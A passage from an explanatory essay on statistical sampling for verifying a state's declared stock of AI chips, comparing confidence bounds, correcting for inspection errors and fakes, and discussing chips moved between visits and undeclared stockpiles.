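| Share of entries in error | Freight company, errors both ways | Inventory, errors both ways | Medium-size manufacturer, overstatements only | Large manufacturer, overstatements only |
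|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| 1% | 37.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 90.8% | 74.8% |

A listed chip can be absent but cannot be present twice, so missing chips are more like the last two columns, where all the errors go in the same direction. Even at an error rate of 30%, the intervals for those two companies contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

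More careful sampling did not fix the low coverage. At the 0.5% error rate, coverage fell from 23.3% to 7.5% when Neter and Loebbecke sorted the medium-size manufacturer's accounts into 20 size classes and sampled each class separately, and was 5.2% when they sampled accounts in proportion to their size.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review for the US National Research Council, reports separately how often the upper and lower bounds held. For the same manufacturer at the 0.5% error rate, the lower bound on the error held in every sample, but the upper bound, which should have held in 97.7% of samples, held in only 23.3%.

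The review also reports a simulation by Frost and Tamura (1987) in which all errors were overstatements. The true error should have exceeded the upper end of their 95% intervals 2.5% of the time, but in samples of 100 with an error rate of 1%, it did so 48.5% of the time. This rate depended almost entirely on the average number of errors in a sample. It was about 33% with two expected errors, 14% with eight, and 5% with 64, whatever the sample size.

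The inspectors' 47 missing chips are less reassuring than this measure suggests, because 40 of them came from one building. The whole sample carries about as much information as two missing chips drawn independently, as a calculation below shows. Under a textbook rule, the normal interval for a very small share requires about 80 independent cases.

### Counting sites instead of chips

The simplest repair is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 or 1.645 with a larger one from the *t distribution*, which allows for error in the standard error itself. The multiplier is larger when fewer independent observations go into the standard error. Statisticians call the number of these observations the *degrees of freedom*.

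Inspectors should base the degrees of freedom for the t multiplier on the number of sites, because the standard error mostly reflects differences between sites. Counting the 4,000 chips instead would make the multiplier almost the same as the normal one. *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, by Ashley, Lee and Barden, statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office, uses the number of sampled clusters minus the number of classes. For the chip inspection, this is 20 − 3 = 17. The multiplier for a two-sided interval is then 2.11, and the interval runs from about −2,600 to 14,600. The one-sided upper bound is 6,000 + 1.74 × 4,094, or about 13,100.

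Even 17 degrees of freedom seems too many, because small sites account for 91% of the variance and inspectors visited only five of them. Satterthwaite's formula, a standard correction, gives more weight to the classes that contribute most of the variance. It yields about five degrees of freedom, which raises the upper bound to about 14,200.

The t interval still assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically around the true total, and it has zero width when the standard error is zero, however large the multiplier.

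### An effective sample of 356 chips

Another approach is to work out how many individually drawn chips would have given the same precision, and then use a method designed for small counts. The estimated share of missing chips is 6,000/1,000,000, or 0.6%, and its standard error is 0.4094%. If inspectors had drawn n chips straight from a national list, the variance of the share would have been about p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the actual variance gives the *effective sample size*:

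n* = 0.006 × 0.994/0.004094² ≈ 356.

The 4,000 checks were therefore worth about 356 independent ones, of which 0.6%, or about 2.1, were missing.

A *Wilson interval* could be calculated from these numbers. The normal interval uses a standard error estimated from the sample. The Wilson interval calculates a standard error from each possible true share, and includes that share if the estimate lies within the usual number of standard errors of it. It never includes negative values, and its 95% upper bound here is about 17,400 chips. Kott and colleagues say it works well for simple random samples. Clustered samples need an adjustment, such as using the effective sample size in place of the actual one.

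Korn and Graubard preferred an exact binomial calculation, which they adapted to surveys in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998). For a simple random sample, the binomial upper bound is the share of missing chips at which there would be a 5% chance of a count as low as the one observed. Finding two missing among 356 gives a bound of about 1.8%. Korn and Graubard put the effective sample size and effective count, which need not be whole numbers, into the same formula. An effective sample size of 356 and an effective count of 2.1 give an upper bound of about 18,000 missing chips.

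They then shrink the effective sample to allow for the small number of sites. They divide the t multiplier for the full number of chips by the one for the degrees of freedom, square the result, and multiply the effective sample by it. With 17 degrees of freedom, the factor is (1.645/1.740)² = 0.89, which reduces the effective sample to about 318 and raises the upper bound to about 19,200. With five degrees of freedom, the bound would be about 23,000.

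This is clearly better than the normal bound of 12,700, and inspectors could calculate it from the same estimate and standard error. But any fault in the standard error also affects this bound. Ashley and colleagues quote an example from Korn and Graubard themselves, in which a tenth of all clusters contain only positive cases and the rest contain none. Researchers draw ten clusters and check all 100 units in each. In 35% of draws they find no positive cases, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% when the true share is 10%.

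The fault arises because the effective sample size is undefined when inspectors find no missing chips, so the method uses the full number of checks instead. After a clean sample in the invented country, it would treat the 4,000 chips as independent and give an upper bound of about 750 missing chips, so inspectors should not use it in that case.

Ashley and colleagues also tested the method by simulation. They put 20,000 transactions into 200 clusters, concentrated the errors in some of the clusters, and checked ten transactions in each sampled cluster. The method's bounds usually held more often than the stated 95%, but when only a few clusters were drawn, they held less than 91% of the time for some error rates. Unequal weights are another worry. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a New Zealand gambling survey on which statisticians wanted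 to use the method. That survey had small clusters and widely varying weights, unlike the surveys in Korn and Graubard's tests. Chip weights in the invented country range from 100 to 500.

An upper bound alone may be less reliable than a two-sided interval made by the same method, because the interval's lower end may fail rarely enough to offset an upper end that fails too often. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) gives this skewness as a reason why good one-sided bounds are harder to construct than good two-sided intervals.

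### Stringer's bound for partial losses

The accountant Kenneth Stringer, working with the statistician Frederick Stephan, devised a bound that does not need a standard error. He described it in 1963, and it became widely used with *monetary-unit sampling*, in which auditors draw individual dollars from the accounts and check the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $1,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 invoice. For each sampled invoice, the auditors record the *taint*, the share of its recorded amount that is wrong.

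For chips, the equivalent is to draw sites with probability proportional to the number of declared chips and record the share missing at each. The original inspection did not draw sites this way. Suppose, then, that inspectors make 20 independent draws in proportion to size and find the same three partial losses: 20% of the checked chips at one site, 2.5% at another and 1% at a third. The other 17 draws find nothing missing. The average share is 0.235/20 = 1.175%, so the estimate is 11,750 missing chips. (It is higher than 6,000 because under this design every chip has a weight of 250.)

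A crude upper bound would treat the three depleted sites as empty. The binomial upper limit for three cases in 20 draws is 34.4%, or 344,000 chips. Stringer's bound uses the actual shares:

T_U = N × [p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)t₁ + (p₂ − p₁)t₂ + (p₃ − p₂)t₃].

N is the declared stock, and pⱼ is the binomial upper limit for j cases in 20 draws. This limit is 13.9% for zero cases, 21.6% for one, 28.3% for two and 34.4% for three. The shares missing, from largest to smallest, are t₁, t₂ and t₃.

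| Part of the bound | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit if nothing had been missing | 13.9% of 1,000,000 | 139,100 |
| Site missing 20% | 7.7% × 0.20 | 15,400 |
| Site missing 2.5% | 6.65% × 0.025 | 1,700 |
| Site missing 1% | 6.1% × 0.01 | 600 |
| Stringer bound | | About 157,000 |

The first row is the bound for a sample with no missing chips under this design. Each partial loss raises the bound, and the largest loss raises it the most. Most of the bound therefore comes from sites that inspectors did not visit.

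In simulations on accounting data, the Stringer bound held at least as often as its stated confidence level requires. But *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that nobody had proved that it always would, and that the literature lacked even an intuitive explanation of the formula. It also notes that the bound can be far too high when errors are small, so an auditor may demand expensive extra work from a client whose accounts are fine.

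Auditors have tried to lower the Stringer bound by using more information about the sizes of the errors they find. The *multinomial bound* sorts taints into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents per dollar. In one comparison it was tighter than the Stringer bound and held about 95% of the time, although its true confidence level is unknown. Other methods assume a mathematical form for the taints or start from a prior belief about them. Swinamer compared several methods on real and simulated accounts and found that none was best in every case.

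Such assumptions may suit clerical errors, which auditors have studied in many companies. They are much harder to defend for diversion, because an inspector who sees only small losses has no basis for assuming that large ones are rare. When the sample contains no errors, the multinomial bound is no lower than the one auditors already had.

### Betting against a possible total

In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed a method proven to work for any pattern of errors, provided that each error lies between zero and the full recorded amount. In the proof, the only randomness comes from the auditor's draw of the sample.

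The proof uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed total before each site is drawn. If the proposed total is correct, every bet is fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, by Ville's inequality. Inspectors therefore reject a proposed total if the gambler betting against it reaches $20.

A simplified version works for the same 20 independent draws. Inspectors test the claim that a share m of the declared stock is missing. After each visit, they multiply the gambler's money by

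(1 − f)/(1 − m),

where f is the share of checked chips that are missing at that site. If m is correct, f averages m over all possible draws, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. This remains true when f comes from a random sample of 200 chips, because the sample share is right on average.

To test whether 20% of the stock is missing, inspectors multiply the gambler's money by 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each of the 17 complete sites, and by 1.00, 1.22 and 1.24 for the other three. The gambler ends with about $67, which is above the $20 threshold, so inspectors reject 20%. In the test of 10%, the gambler ends with $6.35, so inspectors cannot reject it. The gambler reaches $20 when the tested share is about 15.0%, which gives an upper bound of 150,000 missing chips.

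This is slightly lower than the Stringer bound of 157,000, and it has a guarantee. With no missing chips, the calculation would give 139,000, the same as for a clean sample.

The simplified gambler makes the largest bet that cannot lead to debt. This suits a sample with small losses, but a single visit to an empty site would reduce the gambler's wealth to zero and leave inspectors without a useful limit. Shekhar and colleagues use smaller bets that change with the findings. Any betting rule is valid if it uses only information from before the next draw, so the choice among such rules affects only how tight the bound is.

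Their full method also draws without replacement, which makes later visits more informative. Suppose inspectors have counted sites holding half of the declared stock and found them complete. If 10% of the national stock is missing, the missing chips must make up 20% of the uncounted stock. Drawing another site in proportion to size and finding it complete then multiplies the gambler's money by up to 1/0.8 = 1.25, compared with 1/0.9 = 1.11 at the start. But this calculation requires the exact loss at each visited site, so inspectors would have to count those sites in full or add an allowance for checking only 200 chips.

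The bound holds simultaneously after every visit, so inspectors can check it each time and stop as soon as it is low enough. Doing this with an ordinary 95% bound would raise the risk of error above 5%.

Inspectors could also use predictions of which sites have losses, perhaps from remote location checks. In the financial version, an AI system scores each transaction, and accurate scores reduce the number that people must examine. Bad scores make the audit less efficient but don't invalidate the bound. This matters for chips because a state might be able to corrupt the predictions, which could loosen the bound but could not make it fail more often than stated.

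*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the method that further reduces the number of checks, and applies it to checking species labels for wildlife conservation payments. The new method sorts records into groups, predicts the errors in each, and directs experts to the groups with the most uncertainty. Inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased. On 33,403 labels from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021, and an ordinary normal interval would have needed 1,481 even if the true variance were known.

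Chip inspectors should not expect the same savings. Experts can check any wildlife record without traveling to a site. Also, two percentage points of a million chips is 20,000 chips. Better predictions would help inspectors choose sites, but inspectors would still have to visit enough of them to rule out the possibility that a few had been emptied.

### Losses at sites nobody visited

The Korn-Graubard bound of about 19,000 and the betting bound of 150,000 come from different sampling designs, but that is not the main reason for the gap, because the original inspection cannot support a guaranteed bound as low as 19,000 either.

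When a sample of that design found no missing chips, the limit was 164,000 chips, because a state that emptied eight particular sites would escape detection in slightly more than 5% of draws. Suppose the state empties those eight sites and also takes a few chips from many of the others. In the same draws, inspectors still visit none of the emptied sites, but they find some chips missing elsewhere. If their method then gave a bound of 19,000 chips, that bound would be too low in more than 5% of draws.

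Finding missing chips therefore cannot lower a bound that has to hold wherever the losses are. (A contrived method could give a low bound for one rare combination of findings and a high bound for all others, but inspectors would have no reason to trust a method whose bound fell as they found more chips missing.) For the 47 missing chips, a guaranteed bound would be at least 164,000, and probably a few thousand higher to allow for thinly spread losses that could produce the same findings.

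The lower figures of 12,700 to 23,000 rely on the unvisited sites resembling the visited ones. If the state has emptied one large site, at least 50,000 chips are missing, but inspectors have a 50% chance of not visiting that site. If they miss it and the rest of their findings look like the example, they will report a bound far below 50,000. A stated 95% upper bound could therefore be below the true number in about half of all draws.

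The assumption is reasonable if chips disappear through bad record-keeping or petty theft at many independently run sites, but not if one government directs the removals.

Independent evidence could justify part of the assumption. If the sample had been clean, proof that no site had lost more than a tenth of its chips would have cut the limit to about 16,400. But in this example, inspectors found 20% of the checked chips missing at one small site. That casts serious doubt on a 10% cap, so they could no longer use it to lower the limit.

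### Lower bounds for accusations, upper bounds for assurances

A government needs a lower bound to accuse a state of losing at least a given number of chips, and an upper bound to judge whether a dangerous number could be missing. The same sample can be strong evidence for one purpose and weak evidence for the other.

In financial auditing, the choice between an upper and a lower bound depends on who would suffer from a mistake. An auditor who certifies a company's assets may be liable if they turn out to be overstated, so the auditor wants an upper bound on the error. A tax agency that demands more money wants a lower bound on the underpayment, to avoid charging people more than they owe. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* notes that researchers had concentrated on upper bounds and largely neglected lower ones.

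Accusing someone of having missing chips resembles an American health-care audit. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, pays clinics and other providers for each claim they submit. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (Norris, 2018) describes how auditors in California examine a random sample from as many as a million claims and decide how much of each sampled claim should not have been paid. They scale the disallowed amount up to all the claims, and the provider must repay that total "or some related amount". If the auditors demand the estimate itself, they will ask for too much in roughly half of all audits. Demanding a lower confidence bound protects the provider but recovers less money.

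The *minimum sum method*, designed for Medicare fraud investigations, gives a lower bound without using the bell curve. It suits claims that are either entirely correct or entirely wrong. Auditors first use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the smallest number of wrong claims consistent with their sample. They then assume that the wrong claims they did not find are the cheapest ones.

Suppose a clinic has submitted 500 claims of $20 and 500 of $200, and auditors examine 100 at random. They find 20 wrong claims, ten of each size, worth $2,200. Scaling up by ten gives an estimate of $22,000. At 95% confidence, at least about 140 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The auditors have found 20 of these and count the other 120 as $20 each, so the lower bound is $2,200 + 120 × $20 = $4,600. The clinic probably owes much more, but it would struggle to argue that $4,600 is too high.

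Norris also mentions *penny sampling*, which treats every penny claimed as a separate unit and calculates an exact binomial interval. It works only if all the errors are overpayments. The equivalent condition for chips is that all the errors are shortfalls, which holds if inspectors do not offset missing chips against extra chips found elsewhere.

Chip inspectors can apply the minimum sum idea by finding the smallest national loss that would produce an estimate at least as high as theirs, 6,000, in over 5% of draws. No loss at a single small site can do this, because inspectors have only a 5% chance of visiting it. Losses of about 300 chips at each of two small sites are enough. Inspectors have nearly a 10% chance of visiting at least one of the two, and if they visit just one, they have about an even chance of finding 60 or more chips missing there. Each missing chip they find adds 100 to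 the estimate, so 60 bring it to 6,000. Other arrangements require larger losses, so the 95% lower bound is about 600 missing chips.

| Method | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −700 | 12,700 |
| t, 17 degrees of freedom | −1,100 | 13,100 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | −2,200 | 14,200 |
| Wilson, effective sample of 356 | 2,100 | 17,400 |
| Korn-Graubard, 17 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 19,200 |
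| Valid wherever the losses are | 600 | At least 164,000 |

The normal and t lower bounds are negative, so they would not support any accusation, even though inspectors have seen 47 empty places. The Wilson and Korn-Graubard bounds are more useful, but they depend on the estimated standard error. A government that expects the accused state to challenge its statistics should use 600. Each bound in the last row has a 5% risk of error, so a statement that used both would have 90% confidence.

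Inspectors can probably raise the lower bound without visiting more sites, by counting every chip at the three depleted sites. Their samples suggest that about 500 chips are missing from the large site, 250 from the medium one and 200 from the small one. If full counts confirmed these figures, the inspectors would know, with no sampling error, that at least 950 chips were missing. The counts would barely change the upper bound, which depends on the 130 sites they have not visited.

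## Correcting for fakes and inspection mistakes

All the estimates and limits so far assume that inspectors classify every checked chip correctly. But they might accept a fake as genuine, or misread a serial number and record a chip as missing when it is in its rack. An indictment unsealed in March 2026 alleges that smugglers used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which notes that the charges are only accusations.

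*Detection sensitivity*, s, is the probability that inspectors recognize a missing or substituted chip when they check it. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that they record a chip as missing when it is present. Medical researchers usually quote the *specificity*, 1 − f, instead. A chip that is away for a verified innocent reason is not a false alarm, because inspectors have already entered 0 for it.

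### Correcting the estimated share

If a share p of the chips is missing, the share that inspectors record as missing will on average be

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

The first term covers the missing chips that inspectors recognize, and the second covers the present chips that they wrongly report. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to use it. In the invented country, inspectors estimated that 6,000 of 1,000,000 chips were missing, so r is 0.6%. If s is 90% and f is 0.1%, the corrected share is (0.006 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.56%, which is about 5,600 chips. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Other error rates would change the estimate much more:

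| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 0 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 0 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5,600 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 1% | −4,500 |

False alarms have such a large effect because nearly all the chips are present. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would expect to record about 10,000 chips as missing even if none were. That is more than the 6,000 they estimated, so the formula returns a negative number.

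Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result means the recorded share is incompatible with the assumed error rates, whatever the true share is. An unusual sample or a wrong assumption about s or f could cause this. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) replaces negative estimates with zero. Chip inspectors could do the same, but they should first check their assumed false-alarm rate. In this example, 40 of the 47 missing chips came from one small site. Scattered reading errors are unlikely to produce that pattern, so the assumed rate of 1% is probably too high.

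Before a government accuses anyone, it should also know what share of the chips recorded as missing are really missing. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this share the *positive predictive value*, which equals s × p/r. With a sensitivity of 90%, this share would be about 83% if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, but only about 17% if the rate were 0.5%.

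The simplest remedy is to have a second inspector recheck every chip recorded as missing. This adds little work, since only 47 of the 4,000 chips were. If the two inspectors' mistakes were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would fall to one in a million. Nuclear inspectors take a similar approach. The IAEA (1985) planned its accounting checks for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%, and expected follow-up of anomalies to bring false alarms far below 5%.

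Without a second look, inspectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would record four chips as missing on average in a country with no missing chips, and would record none less than 2% of the time. Stevenson describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that tolerates positive results up to a set number. For chips, looking again seems better, because allowing four false alarms would also allow four chips that are really missing.

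Once follow-up has made false alarms negligible, inspectors can divide the estimate by s. If s differs between sites, they should correct each group separately. Suppose s is 90% at large and medium sites but 50% at small ones. The corrected estimate is then 1,000/0.9 + 1,000/0.9 + 4,000/0.5, or about 10,200 missing chips. Using 90% for every site would give only about 6,700.

### Single chips and whole sites

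If inspectors find no unaccounted chips in the sample, dividing by the sensitivity s leaves the estimate at zero. They have to recalculate the upper limit instead, and the result depends on whether their mistakes at a site are independent.

Suppose the state has emptied a site and put a substitute in every slot, and inspectors recognize each substitute with a probability of only 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 checked substitutes pass is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%. Inspectors would almost certainly catch at least one, so a clean sample would still support the same limit of 164,000 chips as under perfect detection. The same effect appears in testing herds for disease. *Evaluation using latent class models of the diagnostic performances of three ELISA tests*, which studied a bacterial infection of cattle, sheep and goats, found that the chance of recognizing an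 infected herd rose quickly with the number of animals tested, although each test often missed an infected animal.

The calculation fails if one cause makes all 200 checks go wrong together. The copies may all be good enough to pass the one check that inspectors use, or the operator may have corrupted the device that reads the serial numbers. If g is the chance that inspectors see through such a deception at a site, the chance that a visit reveals the loss is

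h = g × [1 − (1 − s × p)^m],

where p is now the share of the site's chips that is missing and m is the number of chips checked there. The part in square brackets is the formula from animal-disease surveys. Checking more chips brings it closer to 1, but h can never exceed g. If g is 1/2, inspectors who check 50,000 chips at an emptied site will still be fooled half the time.

A low chance of recognizing affected herds also makes disease surveys larger. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* planned a survey of Swedish sheep herds to have a 95% chance of detecting the bacterium if it was present in 1% of herds. The survey needed 315 herds with a 95% chance of recognizing each affected herd, and would have needed about 600 with a 50% chance. The researchers could reach that 95% chance of recognition by taking enough samples from each herd, assuming that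 a tenth of the adult sheep in an affected herd were shedding the bacterium. Chip inspectors can't overcome a site-wide deception by sampling more chips at the site.

### The limit when an emptied site can pass inspection

Suppose an emptied site passes inspection half the time, independently of the others. The state now escapes detection if, at every emptied site, inspectors either do not visit or are deceived. For a single large site, the chance of escape rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

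The largest loss with at least a 5% chance of escaping now consists of eight large sites, two medium sites and two small ones. Inspectors visit five of the ten large sites, so at least three of their visits must be to emptied ones:

| Emptied large sites visited | Chance | Chance that all of them pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.222 | 1/8 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 1/16 | 0.0347 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 1/32 | 0.0069 |
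| Total | 1 | | 0.0694 |

For the two medium sites, inspectors visit neither with probability 0.558, one with probability 0.385 and both with probability 0.058. The chance of escape there is 0.558 + 0.385 × 1/2 + 0.058 × 1/4 = 0.764. The same calculation for the two small sites gives 0.951. Multiplying the three results gives

0.0694 × 0.764 × 0.951 = 0.0505.

These twelve sites hold 400,000 + 20,000 + 2,000 = 422,000 chips. Emptying another site of any size would lower the chance of escaping detection to below 5%. The limit from a clean sample therefore rises from 164,000 to at least 422,000.

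The limit could be much higher if the deceptions are not independent. If the same copies fool either every inspection team or none, and each outcome is equally likely, each emptied site still passes half the time, but the state could empty all 150 sites and escape detection half the time. The limit would then be the full declared stock of 1,000,000 chips.

The next table assumes independence and shows how the limit changes with the chance that inspectors recognize an emptied site when they visit it.

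| Chance of recognizing an emptied site | Sites emptied | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 large, 1 medium, 4 small | 164,000 |
| 90% | 4 large, 1 small | 201,000 |
| 80% | 4 large, 2 medium, 3 small | 223,000 |
| 50% | 8 large, 2 medium, 2 small | 422,000 |
| 25% | 10 large, 22 medium, 4 small | 724,000 |
| 0% | All 150 | 1,000,000 |

If inspectors always pass an emptied site, the sample will be clean whether the country has all its chips or none, so it sets no useful limit on how many are missing. The limit already reaches 1,000,000 when the chance of recognizing an emptied site is just under 14%, because there is then at least a 5% chance that 20 emptied sites would all pass.

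Better checks help more than extra visits. If inspectors visited all 150 sites but recognized an emptied site only half the time, they would still have a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of missing all four of a set of emptied large sites, so the limit would be 200,000 chips. Raising the chance of recognition from 50% to 90% would give almost the same limit with the original 20 visits.

### Measuring how often inspectors are fooled

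Inspectors can measure sensitivity with blind tests. A separate team plants substitutes among genuine chips, and inspectors check them without knowing which chips are substitutes or whether the visit is a test. If they recognize all 60 planted substitutes, the 95% lower bound on their sensitivity is 0.05^(1/60), or about 95%. Assuming no false alarms, 95% sensitivity would raise the estimate of missing chips only from 6,000 to about 6,300.

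Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more checks. By the rule of three, inspectors would have to classify about 3,000 chips known to be present without a mistake to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Edwards and colleagues show how imprecise the correction can be with few checks. In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance arose because researchers had evaluated the test on only 32 uninfected people.

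Tests with single planted chips do not measure site-wide deception. To measure that, the testing team would have to stage whole sites, or at least whole halls, as convincingly as a state would. This is expensive, and even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt. If inspectors recognize all 20 of 20 staged sites, the 99% lower bound on their chance of recognizing one is 0.01^(1/20), or about 79%. Using a 99% bound takes up 1 percentage point of the permitted 5% risk of error, leaving 4 points for an unlucky draw of sites. At a 79% recognition rate, the largest loss with at least a 4% chance of escaping detection is five large sites and two small ones, so a clean sample would support a limit of 252,000 chips.

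Such tests may also overstate how well inspectors detect fakes, because a state can make better fakes than the testing team did. Even without an adversary, performance can drop outside the laboratory. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* reports that a blood test had a sensitivity of 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study and 75–80% in later field trials. Inspectors should therefore publish the limit for several values of g, including some well below their test score.

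Repeat inspections at real sites can be used to estimate how many fakes inspectors miss. Suppose two teams independently check the same chips. The first recognizes 40 fakes and the second 36, including 30 that both recognize. The first team found 30 of the second team's 36, so its sensitivity is about 83%. The total number of fakes is then about 40/0.83 = 48, of which the two teams together found 46. However, if both teams use the same method, they may miss the same fakes, and the true total could be much higher, so the second team should use a different kind of check.

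A cryptographic identity check is the most promising candidate. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity when switched on. Avellar and Grunewald note that serial numbers can be forged, and suggest using them only for screening, with the cryptographic check for confirmation because it takes longer.

Inspectors could apply a second check to a random subsample, such as 20 of the 200 chips that pass the first check at each site. At a large site, each chip in the first sample represents 500 chips, so each chip in the subsample represents 5,000. For each one that fails, inspectors add 5,000 to the national estimate of unaccounted chips. They don't need to know how often the first check goes wrong, provided the second is reliable.

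The subsample also guards against a site where every chip is a copy without a valid key, because a single check will expose the deception. That would bring the limit for emptied sites back to 164,000. If 14% of a site's chips are copies, twenty checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors still have to make sure that the reply comes from the chip in front of them, and they have to treat a chip that won't switch on as unresolved.

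### Including the uncertainty in a confidence interval

When inspectors have found some missing chips, their interval should account for uncertainty in the error rates s and f as well as sampling error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that several common intervals treat both rates as exactly known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval accounts for uncertainty in the rates but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

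Bayer and colleagues built an interval that avoids this. They describe the uncertainty about r, s and f with separate probability distributions, draw many random values from each, and put each set of three into the correction formula. For the upper end, they use distributions weighted toward a high recorded share, a low sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate, since each of these raises the estimate.

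In their simulations, which measured sensitivity on 60 known positives and the false-alarm rate on 300 known negatives, these intervals contained the true share at least as often as claimed. But some were 12 percentage points wide, which would be 120,000 chips in the invented country. When the simulated test produced false alarms, intervals that ignored them almost never contained the true share. Bayer and colleagues say that multistage cluster designs need further work, so inspectors should not apply the method directly to a sample of 20 sites. Splitting the 5% risk between the blind tests and the draw is cruder, but it remains valid if the tests are realistic.

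### Chips that move between visits

Even inspectors who classify every chip correctly can count a chip twice if it moves during the inspection round. Suppose two medium sites list 10,000 chips each but hold only 10,000 between them. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and find it full. If the state moves the chips and changes their labels before the inspectors reach the second site on Thursday, they will find that site full too. If they had visited both sites on Monday, they would have found one empty and added 40,000 to the national estimate.

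In the extreme case, a state that always knew the next site in advance could fill every site from one stock of 50,000 chips, and inspectors might find no chips missing from their sample even if the country was missing 950,000. Moving and installing 50,000 chips within days would be very difficult, but smaller transfers would not be. If operators also learned the drawn serial numbers early, they would need only 200 chips per visit. Inspectors should therefore reveal the serial numbers only after they arrive, and check the chips' cryptographic identities, which relabeling can't change.

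Honest transfers can cause errors too. An operator might move 500 chips from one site to another on Wednesday and update both lists. If inspectors visit the first site on Tuesday and the second on Friday, and use each site's latest list, those chips will have two chances of selection. If they visit the sites in the opposite order, the chips will have no chance. Using every site's list as of the cut-off time solves this problem, because each serial number then appears on only one list.

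The reference date fixes where each chip should have been, but inspectors who arrive four days later cannot see whether it was there. Inspecting all sites simultaneously would prevent the state from moving a chip between sites so that it is counted twice. This would take 20 teams for 20 sites, although the visits need not start at exactly the same time. If two sites are six hours apart by road and both visits take place within the same six-hour period, the same chip cannot be counted at both, unless the state can fly it across.

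Simultaneous checks do not stop a state from filling gaps with chips from the 130 sites inspectors are not visiting. Preventing that requires short notice and some control over chip movements throughout the country. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a mobile missile left its production plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The United States combined these notices with unique identifiers, data on missile movements and inspections at bases. An agreement could similarly require a state to report every chip transfer during an inspection round, but chips fit in ordinary trucks and are much harder to watch than missiles. Inspectors would probably have to seal the loading docks or guard the exits at the largest sites to know the reports were complete.

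## Chips that the declaration leaves out

Sealing the exits works only at sites the state has declared. If the state keeps 30,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors cannot draw their serial numbers, so each chip has an inclusion probability of zero. A chip's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, so these chips have no defined weight.

Weighting the declared chips differently cannot account for chips left out of the declaration. The weights are calculated from the state's own list, so they would still add up to 1,000,000 if the country held twice that many chips. Checking more of the declared chips does not help either, since inspectors could count all 1,000,000 without learning of an undeclared warehouse.

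The upper limits also cover only declared chips, including the limit of 164,000 after a clean sample. Inspectors can allow for a closed site by adding its listed stock, but a hidden site has no listed stock, so they need a figure from outside the declaration.

### The national balance

Inspectors can get that figure by comparing the chips that entered the country with those that the state can account for:

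undeclared gap = chips produced or imported − verified exports − verified scrap − declared stock.

Suppose sales records show that suppliers have delivered 1,050,000 chips to the invented country, and officials have verified that owners exported or scrapped 20,000 of them. The country should still hold 1,030,000 chips but declares only 1,000,000, so its declaration leaves out 30,000. Inspectors also estimate that 6,000 of the declared chips are missing, which brings the total of unaccounted chips to 36,000.

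Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Covert data centers may be hard to detect, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many of them.

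Sellers' records are better for this purpose than the inspected state's import records, which leave out smuggled chips. If smugglers brought 10,000 chips into the country and hid them in a warehouse, a balance based on import records would be 10,000 too low.

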